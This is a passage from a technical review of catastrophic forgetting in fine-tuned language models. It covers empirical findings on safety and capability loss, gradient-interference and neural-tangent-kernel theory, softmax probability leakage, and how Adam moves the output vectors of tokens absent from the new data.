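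The safety tasks started with higher scores, mostly above 90%, so they had further to fall. One set of yes/no common-sense questions started at only about 61%, where guessing scores 50%. Starting scores can't explain the whole difference, though, because accuracy on the four-option science questions started at about 77%, where guessing scores 25%, and hardly fell in any pairing. Ung and colleagues also found that the loss function curved more sharply around the weights reached by training on ToxiGenQA or BBQ, so a change of a given size could do more damage. Scores on SaFeRDialogues, where the curve was flatter, fell by less than five points in every pairing.

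The forgetting was uneven across groups of people. On ToxiGenQA, accuracy fell most for statements about Muslims, whichever capability task came second. In the worst case, it fell by 10.1 points more than the average. Jewish people and Native Americans were also among the five worst-affected of the 13 groups. On BBQ, age and disability were always among the four worst-affected of the nine categories.

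These results concern judgements and polite replies, not how often a model refuses harmful requests. Ung and colleagues chose a model without chat training because refusals would have interfered with the experiment. They cite work by Qi and colleagues (2023) in which safety scores declined even after fine-tuning on harmless data.

Safety may not always be unusually fragile. Harmon and colleagues grouped multiple-choice tests of moral judgement, truthfulness and safety into one category, and models lost about the same share of their performance there as elsewhere. OpenMath2, for example, lost 54% of what it could lose in this category and 53% overall. But a model only has to pick the right option in these tests, so they could easily miss a change in what it will or won't do.

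### What makes the loss larger or smaller

Findings conflict on whether larger models forget more. Luo and colleagues found that they do. On MMLU, the average relative fall was 9.5% for the BLOOMZ model with 1.1 billion weights and 18.4% for the one with 7.1 billion. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models generally forgot less, and they cite a 2022 study by Ramasesh and colleagues that found the same pattern in pretrained models of up to about 100 million weights. Wang and colleagues point out that the tasks in that study mostly shared a format, so it could not show much format specialisation.

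Much of the conflict comes from differences in how much each model could lose. The smaller BLOOMZ model started 2 points above guessing on MMLU and ended slightly below it, while the larger one started 8 points above and ended less than 1 point above. Both lost nearly all of their lead over guessing, so we can learn little from them about whether size protects a model. Among the code models that Harmon and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-Coder shows no clear trend in raw points, with losses of 6.8, 7.6, 8.0 and 6.4 from the smallest version (3 billion weights) to the largest (32 billion). But the larger versions started with higher scores, and as a share of what each version could lose, the losses were 13%, 13%, 11% and 9%.

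Larger models do not always lose a smaller share of their abilities. After reinforcement learning with no pretraining text, the three versions of GPT-3, from smallest to largest, lost 35%, 28% and 38% of their French translation scores. Larger models do seem to lose a smaller share in typical current training, but the evidence comes from a few model families and doesn't include the largest models now in use.

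Longer pretraining may make a model easier to damage by fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always gave better scores. After fine-tuning on human preferences about chat answers, the version with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3% lower than the one with 2.3 trillion on a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on a test of science questions. Its results had dropped to the level of a version with half as much pretraining.

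The saved versions also had different learning rates when they were saved, which might have distorted the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained their own small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens each, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the noise damaged its predictions on web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. At first the benefits of more pretraining outweighed the extra fragility, but when the changes to the weights were large enough, the fragility eventually outweighed the benefits.

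This reversal did not appear in models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which may be too little pretraining for models of that size. In OLMo-1B, it began at about 2,500 tokens per weight. If it depends on that ratio, a 7-billion-weight model would reach it only after about 17 trillion tokens. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion, which is fairly close.

The amount of fine-tuning matters too, but much of the damage comes early. Reynolds's model lost its ability to do its language task within 1,000 steps, and mT5 adopted the format of its new answers within a few hundred. Luo and colleagues saw a more gradual decline as they trained on one task after another. The learning rate also affects how far the weights move. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a smaller learning rate could avoid much of the loss, though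 not always all of it, with similar gains on the new task.

The variety of the fine-tuning data can matter more than the amount. Harmon and colleagues tested several models fine-tuned from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct. s1.1, trained on a small set of reasoning examples, lost 7.7 points. OpenThinker3, trained on far more data from a mixture of subjects, lost 8.4, while Nemotron Code Reasoning, trained on a large set of code data, lost 17.7. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models also differed in other ways and an earlier OpenThinker model lost 12.6.

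Forgetting may grow with the distance between the new data and the old, but that distance is hard to define. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, pretrained models on web text, fine-tuned them on four small datasets and then measured their loss on web text again. For their largest model, with a billion weights, the final loss was 2.90 nats after LIMA, a set of varied instructions and answers, 3.08 after Python code and 3.13 after GSM8K. The loss was highest, at 3.20, after SciQ, which consists of science questions in ordinary English. SciQ's subject matter is surely closer to web text than Python is, so its short question-and-answer format may explain the higher loss.

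Liu and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap by mixing specialised text into the later part of pretraining. Mixing in 12% mathematics lowered the web-text loss after fine-tuning on GSM8K by 0.12 nats. Mixing in 20% code made the model much better at Python after fine-tuning, but lowered its web-text loss by only 0.005 nats.

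## Why training on one task changes another

Fine-tuning changes a model's old abilities because the model uses the same weights for every task. An update computed from legal questions alters weights that the model also uses to translate French. Researchers use the term "interference" for the resulting change in the translations. They can use calculus to estimate the size of this effect for a single small update.

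### One gradient step

Let g_new be the gradient of the new-task loss, g_old the gradient of the old-task loss at the same weights, and η the learning rate. Plain gradient descent moves the weights by −η g_new. If the step is small, the old loss changes by about

change in old loss ≈ −η (g_old · g_new) + ½ η² (g_newᵀ H g_new)

The dot product g_old · g_new is the sum, over all weights, of the products of the two gradients' entries. It is positive if moving the weights to reduce the new loss also tends to reduce the old one. The first term lowers the old loss when the dot product is positive and raises it when the dot product is negative. The second term accounts for curvature through H, the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss, which describes how the slope of that loss changes as the weights move.

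The same calculation for the new loss has −η (g_new · g_new) as its first term. A vector's dot product with itself is a sum of squares, so this term is never positive, and a small enough step lowers the loss on the new batch. The old task's gradient plays no part in choosing the step. Ruscio and colleagues point out that nothing in the way an update is constructed determines whether it raises or lowers the loss on an old task, so training on one task can improve another by the same mechanism that damages it. Their argument also covers optimisers with momentum, whose steps include earlier gradients.

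The old loss can't fall if the weights are already at a minimum of it. At a minimum, g_old is zero, so the first term vanishes. The curvature can't be negative in any direction, because a small move in that direction would then reduce the loss. So the second term can only raise the old loss or leave it unchanged.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, apply this reasoning to language models. Long pretraining leaves the gradient of the pretraining loss small, so they drop the first term and treat the whole of fine-tuning as one move:

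forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature along the direction moved

If the weights move a distance of 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 in a direction with curvature 100 and by 0.005 in a direction with curvature 1. Doubling the distance quadruples either increase. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) and *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) both rely on this quadratic approximation.

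The approximation is more likely to hold for the overall pretraining loss than for any single ability. Pretraining lowers the average loss over French, Python and everything else in the training text, and the gradient of that average can be zero while the gradients of its parts are large and cancel out. A pretrained model may therefore still have room to improve at translation, and fine-tuning on another task could happen to improve it.

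Watts and colleagues tested whether models with lower curvature forget less. They pretrained small models with sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM. At each step, SAM shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. When the researchers fine-tuned a 60-million-weight SAM model on computer code, its pretraining loss rose by about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for an ordinarily pretrained model that had reached the same loss on the code.

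SAM's advantage remained when Watts and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss, which suggests that SAM doesn't help merely by slowing pretraining down. Slower pretraining could have explained the benefit, since Springer and colleagues had found that longer pretraining makes models more fragile. The advantage also appeared in a larger model, OLMo-2-1B, which had already been pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. Watts and colleagues trained it on another 50 billion tokens with SAM. After fine-tuning on mathematics, its performance on general benchmarks fell 31% less than that of a version trained with the standard recipe.

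The formula also explains why step size matters. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a limit on how far one step can change the log-probability of an old answer. One term of this limit is proportional to the learning rate times the length of the new-task gradient, and another to the square of that product. Batches that the model predicts badly can have long gradients, so they can cause the most forgetting at a given learning rate.

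### An example with two weights

Forgetting can happen even in a model with only two weights. Suppose the model's output is the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input. Both weights are 1, and the old task has one example, with input (1, 1) and correct answer 2. The model gets this right, since 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2.

The new task is also a single example, with input (1, 0) and right answer 3. The model currently answers 1. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is the error times the input, or −2 × (1, 0) = (−2, 0). The second input is zero, so the second weight has no effect on the new answer, and training raises only the first weight. Training stops when the weights reach (3, 1). The new answer is now correct, but the old answer has risen from 2 to 4.

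The model could fit both tasks with weights of (3, −1), which give 3 on the new input and 3 − 1 = 2 on the old one. But (3, 1) and (3, −1) both have zero loss on the new example, so training on that example alone doesn't favour (3, −1). The second weight stays at 1 because its gradient is zero throughout. Training on both examples together would end at (3, −1).

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (1.2, 1), which changes the old answer to 2.2 and raises the old loss from 0 to 0.02. Curvature accounts for the whole rise because the old task started at its minimum, where its gradient was zero. After this step, the old task's gradient is (0.2, 0.2) and the new task's is (−1.8, 0). Their dot product is −0.36, so in the second step the first term of the formula adds 0.036 to the old loss, while curvature adds 0.016. Once training has moved the weights away from the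 old task's minimum, the two gradients oppose each other, and most of the damage comes from the first term.

In this example, any learning rate small enough for training to converge leads to the same endpoint, (3, 1). Lin and colleagues found that smaller learning rates reduced forgetting in language models while giving similar gains on the new task, so their result must depend on something this example lacks. Their runs may have stopped before fitting the new data completely, or different rates may have led to different solutions, which is possible in a network with many layers.

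Some new examples do no harm. If the new input is (1, −1) and the correct answer is 2, training raises the first weight and lowers the second by the same amount, ending at (2, 0). The old input (1, 1) still gives 2, because the two changes cancel.

Training on a new task can also improve a model's performance on an old one. A model with weights (0, 1) gets the old example, input (1, 1), wrong, answering 1 instead of 2. If it trains on input (1, 0) with right answer 1, its weights become (1, 1), and it now gets the old example right even though that example was never in the training data.

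### From two weights to a network

When there is one new example, a short formula gives the change in the old answer of a linear model:

change in old answer = (old input · new input) / (new input · new input) × (new target − current answer to new input)

For the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0), this gives 1/1 × (3 − 1) = 2, as found above. For (1, 1) and (1, −1), the dot product of the inputs is zero, so the old answer doesn't change.

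A neural network is not linear in its weights, but over a small enough region it behaves almost as if it were. The role of the input then passes to the gradient of the network's output, a list of how much the output for that input would change if each weight increased slightly. The dot product of two such lists measures how much a step that raises the output on one input also raises it on another. Researchers call this measure the neural tangent kernel. If K_on holds the kernel values between old and new inputs, and K_nn those among the new inputs, then training until the model fits the new data changes its old outputs by

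change in old outputs = K_on × K_nn⁻¹ × (new targets − current outputs on new inputs)

The last factor is what the model still has to learn. K_nn⁻¹ corrects for overlap among the new examples, so two nearly identical ones don't count twice. K_on carries the result over to the old inputs. The formula doesn't include the old targets, so the old outputs move by the same amount whether that makes them right or wrong.

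Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* to study which pairs of tasks interfere most. They described each task by the directions in weight space that affect its outputs, and measured the angles between the two sets of directions. Their upper limit on forgetting grows as the angles shrink, so they concluded that similar tasks carry the highest risk. In an experiment on recognising handwritten digits rotated by different amounts, networks with less overlap between the first and fifteenth tasks lost less accuracy on the first.

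The theory assumes that the kernel stays constant during training. Doan and colleagues found that this roughly held after the first task on one set of photographs, but the kernel kept changing on the digits.

### Why similar tasks can be safe

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, reached a different conclusion about similarity. They studied linear models with more weights than they need, trained on each task until they fit it perfectly. Many sets of weights then fit the new task, and gradient descent ends at the set closest to where it started. In the two-weight example, every pair whose first weight is 3 fits the new data, so gradient descent moves from (1, 1) to the closest such pair, (3, 1). Even this smallest possible change doubles the old answer.

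When a model learns two tasks once each, and the tasks differ by a single angle θ, the worst possible forgetting is proportional to

cos²θ × (1 − cos²θ)

Forgetting is zero when the angle between the two tasks' directions is 0° or 90°. At 0°, both tasks depend on the same directions, so learning the first already sets everything the second needs. At 90°, the old task's outputs don't depend on the weight changes that the new task requires. Forgetting is largest, at 0.25, when the angle is 45°, as it is between (1, 1) and (1, 0). It is only 0.03 at both 10° and 80°.

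In Doan and colleagues' upper limit on forgetting, overlap and the remaining error are separate factors, so the limit can stay high even when there is little left to learn. Evron and colleagues show that this limit is too loose to support the claim about similar tasks. Their own result agrees with experiments by Ramasesh and colleagues, in which neural networks forgot least when two tasks were very similar or very different. If language models behave the same way, forgetting need not rise steadily with the distance between the old data and the new, which may partly explain why that distance predicts forgetting so poorly.

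Training on a very similar task is safe only if some set of weights fits both tasks. If the new example had the old input (1, 1) but a right answer of 5, the angle would be zero and the model would have to change its old answer. Fine-tuning a language model to answer a familiar question differently creates the same kind of conflict, and adding more weights can't resolve it.

Evron and colleagues also studied the effect of repeating tasks. If the two-weight model trains on the old example again after learning the new one, its weights move from (3, 1) to (2, 0). Training on the new example again moves them to (3, 0), where the model's answer to the old example is 3, down from 4 after the first round. After a third round the answer is 2.5, and the error keeps halving as the weights approach (3, −1). In these linear models, forgetting shrinks towards zero for any number of tasks if they recur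 in a fixed cycle or at random. This supports the idea that pretraining preserves French because French text keeps appearing in the data.

If each task appears only once, a long series of tasks can cause much more forgetting than a pair. Evron and colleagues constructed series in which neighbouring tasks are similar, but most of the earlier tasks lie almost at right angles to the last. As such a series grows, average forgetting approaches the maximum under their definition, even though a single set of weights could fit every task.

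### Predicting the damage before training

The kernel formula uses only quantities available before the new training begins. In *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, an ICML workshop paper, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) used it to predict how every old output would change. They then trained the models and compared the predictions with the actual changes.

In their main test, they froze a pretrained image model and trained only a final linear layer. The formula is exact in that case if the loss is squared error and training converges. For two of the three image models, the predicted and actual changes pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity within 0.00004 of 1. The similarity was about 0.994 for the third, whose training hadn't fully converged. The formula is only approximate for networks whose inner layers also train, but the similarity still exceeded 0.99 in small networks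 of this kind.

Language models don't meet several of these conditions. Full fine-tuning changes the inner layers, which changes the kernel, and LoRA is only approximately linear. Fine-tuning also uses cross-entropy instead of squared error. With softmax, raising one token's probability lowers the total for the others, an effect the formula leaves out. Hidekel and Raviv acknowledge these limits, and all their experiments are on images.

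They also found that the damage was concentrated in a few patterns. They broke down the changes in a model's old outputs into modes, each a fixed pattern of changes across all those outputs. In their tests on small networks, between one and six modes accounted for 50% to 90% of the total squared change. In one test with 500 old outputs, one mode accounted for 78% and four modes for 90%.

Some concentration is expected because a network's kernel responds far more strongly in some modes than in others, whatever the task. To test how much of the concentration this explained, Hidekel and Raviv kept the same kernel but replaced the model's real errors on the new task with random errors of the same overall size. It then took 217 modes to account for 90% of the change. The concentration therefore came mostly from the real errors, which share a structure that random errors lack.

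Fine-tuning data for language models often have that kind of structure. For instance, every example in Wang and colleagues' "True" or "False" training set trained the model to raise the logits of the same two words, and a change shared by so many examples could easily carry over to unrelated prompts. Nobody has shown that this change forms one of Hidekel and Raviv's modes, but that would be consistent with their result.

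The vulnerable modes also shift as training continues. After four more tasks, they had rotated by an average of 26° in a network trained on digits and 34° in one trained on small photographs. The overall strength of the kernel between two tasks predicted the amount of forgetting well for the digits (rank correlation 0.88) but poorly for the photographs (0.36).

### Conflict weight by weight

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested the first term of the step formula more directly in language models. The researchers gave five open models with 1 to 7 billion weights questions from four benchmarks. The questions a model got wrong became its training data, and those it got right served as the old task. The researchers computed the dot product between the gradient for each old question and the gradient for the training data, and ranked the old questions with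 negative dot products by the magnitude of the product.

The table gives the share of old questions that the models forgot on two of the benchmarks, MMLU and MedQA (a set of medical exam questions). It compares the third with the most negative dot products to the third with the least negative ones.

| Model | MMLU, strongest conflict | MMLU, weakest conflict | MedQA, strongest conflict | MedQA, weakest conflict |
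|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.9% | 1.4% | 62.8% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 37.9% | 0.0% | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0% | 0.9% | 46.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.6% | 0.0% | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.2% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 11.1% |

In almost every case, forgetting is heavily concentrated among the questions with the strongest conflict. Llama 3.2 3B on MedQA is the clear exception. The results also show why it can be wrong to assume that old gradients are zero. A model can answer a question correctly while giving the answer a probability of only 50%, so the gradient of the loss on that question is not zero. Such questions may also be the easiest to forget for another reason, since a small change is enough to make a different answer more probable. This could explain part of the contrast in the table.

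The dot product is a sum over weights, so Yang and colleagues could split it into each weight's contribution. They call a weight "collaborative" if its entries in the two gradients have the same sign and "conflicting" if the signs are opposite. Changing a conflicting weight for the new task tends to raise the old loss. They report that conflicting weights typically make up 50% to 75% of the total and collaborative ones 25% to 50%.

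If the signs in two gradients were unrelated, about half the weights would conflict by chance. The Qwen models were close to that, so the split doesn't mean that half of a model's weights are responsible for forgetting. The split is also hard to interpret without knowing how large the contributions are. In one case, 52.9% of the weights in Qwen2.5 3B were collaborative, but their contributions added up to +2,703 against −3,276 from the conflicting ones, so the overall effect was still harmful.

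Whether a weight conflicts depends on the pair of tasks and on the model's current state, so weights don't stay in one group during training. After a model was trained on one benchmark, the number of collaborative weights for that benchmark fell by 8% to 12%, while the number for each of the other three rose by 9% to 24%.

### From one step to a whole run

Fine-tuning takes many steps, so a formula that is accurate for a small change may fail over a whole run. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026), a theoretical study of training without gradients, applies the curvature formula only to changes small enough for the approximation to hold. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, measured how restrictive such a limit is.

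The experiments used models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and each experiment protected 64 facts. It tracked each fact's margin, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely of three wrong ones. A fact counts as forgotten when its margin falls below zero. The models then learned new facts through LoRA with plain gradient descent, usually for 40 steps.

Su and Zhang shifted the weights slightly in one of eight directions, chosen from the gradients of the margins, to build a local model of the training. They replayed the same training batches and recorded how each margin changed. They then used these measurements to predict the effect of new combinations of small shifts. The correlation between predicted and measured changes ranged from 0.974 to 0.998 in 15 validation runs on six models.

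Five predictions about forgetting that the researchers based on this model nevertheless failed on new data. They had registered each prediction and its criterion for success in advance. In one, they expected the direction of random noise added to the weights during training to change the forgetting rate by 14.5 percentage points, but the measured difference was 3.2 points (95% confidence interval −4.3 to 10.5). Another used changes in the facts' responses to rank the facts by how wrong the local model would be about them. The rank correlation was 0.64 on the first data but 0.08 on a fresh set of 128 facts. A third, which estimated the probability of forgetting each fact, narrowly missed its target, with an average error of 0.060 against a limit of 0.05.

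Much of the local model's failure is explained by how far the weights moved during training. In the smallest language model, Qwen3-0.6B, Su and Zhang had checked the local model only for weight changes of up to 0.08. A typical fact had a margin of 0.71, which changed by about 0.50 per unit of movement in the weights. Forgetting it would therefore take a movement of about 1.4, roughly 18 times the largest they had checked. Random variation between batches was enough to move the weights by about 0.77 in 40 steps, so every run left the checked region whether or not it caused forgetting.

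More precise measurements at the starting point wouldn't solve this. Su and Zhang prove that two training processes can agree exactly near the start, including in all their derivatives, and still differ by any amount in how likely they are to end in forgetting.

The same weight change could also affect a fact differently at different points in training. It might lower the fact's margin by 0.1 at one point in a run and by much more at another. For each fact, Su and Zhang calculated how far this variation could move the margin, and compared that with the margin's distance from a boundary just above zero. For about 31% of the facts, the possible movement was too small to reach the boundary, and none of these 1,436 facts was forgotten in any test run. Where the possible movement was at least 16 times the distance, 63% of the facts were forgotten at least once. Su and Zhang could thus use measurements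 made before training to identify many facts that were safe, but they couldn't reliably predict which of the others would be forgotten.

Even this may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning. Under plain gradient descent, doubling a small shift in the weights roughly doubled its effect on the margins throughout the run, but under Adam, which most developers use, this stopped being true after about ten steps.

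The step formula works better if researchers recompute it as the model changes. Ruscio and colleagues did this at each of 128 updates, multiplying the actual step by the current gradient of the old loss. They also tracked the old loss along the path of individual updates, and found that the slope at the start of an update accounted for most of the large increases they sampled, while curvature made some of them larger.

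They also added up the slope estimates over whole runs for the part of the old loss that rises when old answers lose probability to other tokens. In one Pythia-410M run, the estimates added up to a rise of 3.9 nats, and the actual rise was 4.5. In another, they added up to a fall of 0.46 nats, but this part of the loss rose by 0.14. Both totals were about 0.6 nats too low, which was a modest error in the first run but gave the wrong sign in the second.

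## How probability leaves behaviours the training data lack

A model's probabilities for the next token must sum to one, so an old answer can lose most of its probability even if nothing in the new data contradicts it. How much it loses depends on softmax, the weights that prompts share, and the optimiser.

### One step through softmax

Suppose the correct next token is y. The loss is −log p_y, and substituting the softmax formula gives

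loss = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The slope of the second term with respect to any logit zₜ is exp(zₜ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is that token's probability, pₜ. The first term adds −1 for the correct token only. The gradient is therefore pₜ − 1 for the correct token and pₜ for every other token.

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times the learning rate η from the parameters. If training could move the logits directly, the correct token's logit would rise by η(1 − p), and every other token's logit would fall by η times its own probability. The table shows one step with η = 1.

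| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct token | 0.50 | +0.5 | 0.68 |
| Second token | 0.30 | −0.3 | 0.18 |
| Third token | 0.20 | −0.2 | 0.14 |

The changes in the logits always add up to zero. As the model fits the example, 1 − p shrinks and so do all the changes. The logit of a wrong token with a probability of one in a million changes by only a millionth of the learning rate, but always downwards.

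### From one prompt to another

In a real model, the logits depend on weights that all prompts share. For each position in a text, the network computes a hidden state h, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. The last layer stores an output vector w, a list of the same length, for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product h · w.

The gradient for an output vector is the logit's gradient times h. A training step therefore changes a wrong token's output vector by −η × p × h. The model uses the same vector for every other prompt, so for a prompt with hidden state h′ the token's logit changes by

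−η × p × (h · h′)

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, a wrong token has probability 0.2, and the hidden states are (1, 2) for the training prompt and (2, 1) for another prompt. Their dot product is 4, so the token's logit falls by 0.08 on the other prompt, compared with 0.1 on the training prompt. If the other hidden state were (2, −1), the dot product would be zero and the logit wouldn't change.

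Training on English legal questions could in this way lower the logit of "Londres" on a French geography question. The word's probability wouldn't change if every logit fell by the same amount, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But some updates also raise the logits of words that are common in the legal answers, so those words become more probable relative to words that never appear there.

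Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a general version of this formula that covers all the weights. For a small step on one prompt, the change in log-probabilities on another is approximately

−η × A × K × G

G is the list of logit gradients from the training prompt. K is the neural tangent kernel between the two prompts, which reduces to h · h′ if training changes only the output vectors. A accounts for softmax on the second prompt, where any probability one token gains must again come from other tokens. A reply of many tokens requires a longer sum, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which addresses models' refusals of harmless requests, applies the formula only to the first token of the reply.

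To see how these effects build up over a whole run, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 questions with preferred answers. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability of other texts as answers to 500 of the questions. The models never trained on rephrasings of the preferred answers, but these became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. The same words in random order became less likely from the start.

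Ren and Sutherland attribute both results to the balance between similarity and normalisation. Training on a preferred answer raises the probability of similar texts, but this effect weakens as the model fits the answer, and the lowering of every other text's probability then dominates. Scrambled text resembles the answer too little to become more likely. They also found that, in response to a given question, the preferred answers to other training questions became steadily more likely, so the model might answer one question with material from another. The "True" and "False" answers of Wang and colleagues' mT5 model are an extreme case of trained answers spreading in this way.

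### Tokens missing from the new data

Fine-tuning only pushes down the probability of a token that never appears in the new data. Under plain gradient descent, these pushes would hardly matter, because the token's probability is usually tiny and so is its gradient. But Adam takes steps of about the same size for small, steady gradients as for large ones.

For a steady gradient g, Adam's step is approximately

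η × g / (|g| + ε)

where ε is a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. With g at 10⁻⁶, the weight moves by 99% of the full learning rate, about a million times as far as it would under plain gradient descent with the same learning rate. Gradients that keep changing sign cancel out in Adam's running average, but the pushes on an absent token mostly agree. Its probability is always positive, and the hidden states for the new text have a good deal in common.

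In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) tested whether this drift causes forgetting. They trained eight models with 160 million to 12 billion weights on 40 million tokens of Korean text and measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English and code. In the run with Qwen2.5-0.5B, 85,143 of the 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary never occurred as the next token in the Korean text.

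They first checked how far weights with small gradients move. Over 120 steps, the Pythia-410M weights with the smallest gradients travelled about 70% as far as those with the largest, although their gradients were more than 100 times smaller. The weights with the smallest gradients also moved more consistently, with a net movement of 70% of the total distance they travelled, compared with 29% for those with the largest.

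Next, the researchers froze the output weights with the smallest gradients and repeated the training. This removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing the same number of weights outside the input and output vectors removed at most 12%. Freezing input vectors made almost no difference in the four models that store them separately.

They then trained all the weights but raised ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ for the output vectors only. With the higher ε, a weight with a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ moves by 1% of the learning rate instead of 99%. This change removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven models, again with no loss of Korean learning on average.

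| Model | Forgetting with ordinary training (nats) | Removed by freezing output weights | Removed by freezing as many body weights | Removed by raising ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.66 | 31% | 11% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 51% | 12% | 68% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.14 | 31% | 4% | 39% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.36 | 37% | 3% | 48% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.47 | 34% | 0.4% | 45% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.11 | not tested | not tested | 60% |
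| Pythia-12B | 0.10 | not tested | not tested | 65% |

Raising ε slows any output weight with small gradients, so this result alone doesn't single out rare tokens. Han and colleagues tested the role of rare tokens more directly by freezing the output vectors of all tokens that occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the Korean text. This removed 38% to 71% of the forgetting in the same five models they had used for the freezing tests. In each model, the figure was within six percentage points of the one for raising ε.

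The direction of the drift also fits the formula. If absent tokens move by −η × p × h at each step, their vectors should shift together, away from the average hidden state of the new text. After training on Korean, a single shared direction accounted for 66% to 81% of the squared movement of absent tokens, but only 3% to 13% for common ones. The cosine similarity between this direction and the one predicted before training was 0.40 in one setting and 0.65 in another. Both values are well above the 0.02 to 0.03 expected by chance, but below the target of 0.7 that Han and colleagues had set. The formula seems to describe the main influence on these vectors, but not every influence.

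LoRA provides further evidence, because it normally leaves the output vectors frozen. Training the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B along with LoRA increased forgetting from 0.12 to 2.82 nats, and raising ε for that layer removed 91% of it. LoRA's low rank also matters. In TinyLlama, training all the other weights at LoRA's high learning rate caused 5.1 nats of forgetting even with the output layer frozen, compared with 0.06 nats under LoRA.

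The benefit extends to accuracy as well as loss. In an earlier experiment, Han and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on mathematics, with 1% of the original kind of data mixed in. The model's average accuracy on five general tests fell by 3.2 points with ordinary Adam and by 0.5 points when Adam used a higher ε on the output layer.

The method doesn't work well in every run. Pythia-410M's 44% in the table is an average of three runs. Over six runs the average was 33%, and two of the six recovered little and also learned less Korean. Pythia-160M, which is not included in the range for seven models, forgot 3.1 nats at the learning rate that was best for learning Korean, and raising ε at that rate made the forgetting worse. At a learning rate ten times lower, raising ε removed 73% of the forgetting.

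### When the vocabulary is familiar

If absent tokens cause much of the forgetting, a model should forget more when the new data lack more of the old vocabulary. Han and colleagues measured the share of the old text made up of tokens that occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the new text. For the Pythia models, this share was 34% when the new data were mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. Forgetting in Pythia-410M increased in the same order, from 0.04 to 0.08 to 0.66 nats.

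The jump for Korean is partly due to a higher learning rate. When the researchers trained on code at that rate, forgetting rose to 0.32 nats, still half the figure for Korean. The ordering also held in the two other models they tested. But the share of missing vocabulary predicted forgetting less well across models, with a rank correlation of 0.60, so it is more useful for comparing datasets than for predicting how much a given model will forget.

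Fine-tuning on familiar vocabulary causes forgetting in parts of the network other than the output vectors. Han and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the English-language Alpaca instructions and found that raising ε for the output vectors removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting. Freezing the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, removed 28% to 45%, but the models then learned 4% to 15% less from the new data. The same feed-forward weights seem to support both old and new abilities. The model doesn't need to change the output vectors of tokens absent from the new data, so holding those vectors fixed interferes little with learning.

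With KoAlpaca, a Korean instruction dataset, raising ε removed 30% to 43% of the forgetting. But freezing the attention layers, which combine information from different positions, also removed 43% in Pythia-410M and 30% in Pythia-1.4B, while barely reducing learning. These shares can overlap, because freezing one part of the network also affects the others. Han and colleagues leave open whether attention independently causes some of the forgetting.

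Freezing every output vector when fine-tuning on KoAlpaca made forgetting slightly worse in the two Pythia models, even though slowing updates to the vectors of rare tokens reduced it. Han and colleagues suggest that the vectors of common tokens adjust during training in ways that protect old abilities, and that freezing every vector prevents this.

Correcting the output vectors after training hardly helps. Han and colleagues subtracted various fractions of the shared drift from three trained models and undid at most 0.7%, 2.5% and 4.6% of the forgetting. Subtracting all of the drift left forgetting about the same but badly damaged what two of the models had learned of Korean. Subtracting the rest of the vectors' movement instead made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times worse, so that part must have been compensating for some of the damage. By the end of training, the models had adapted to the drift,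 and removing it alone no longer restored the old behaviour. Moving all the weights part of the way back towards their starting values worked better but also lost some of the new learning.

### Leakage and confusion

Many old tasks have a small set of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. Ruscio and colleagues split the loss on such a task into two parts:

−log p(right answer) = −log p(right answer, given that the answer is in the old set) − log p(old set)

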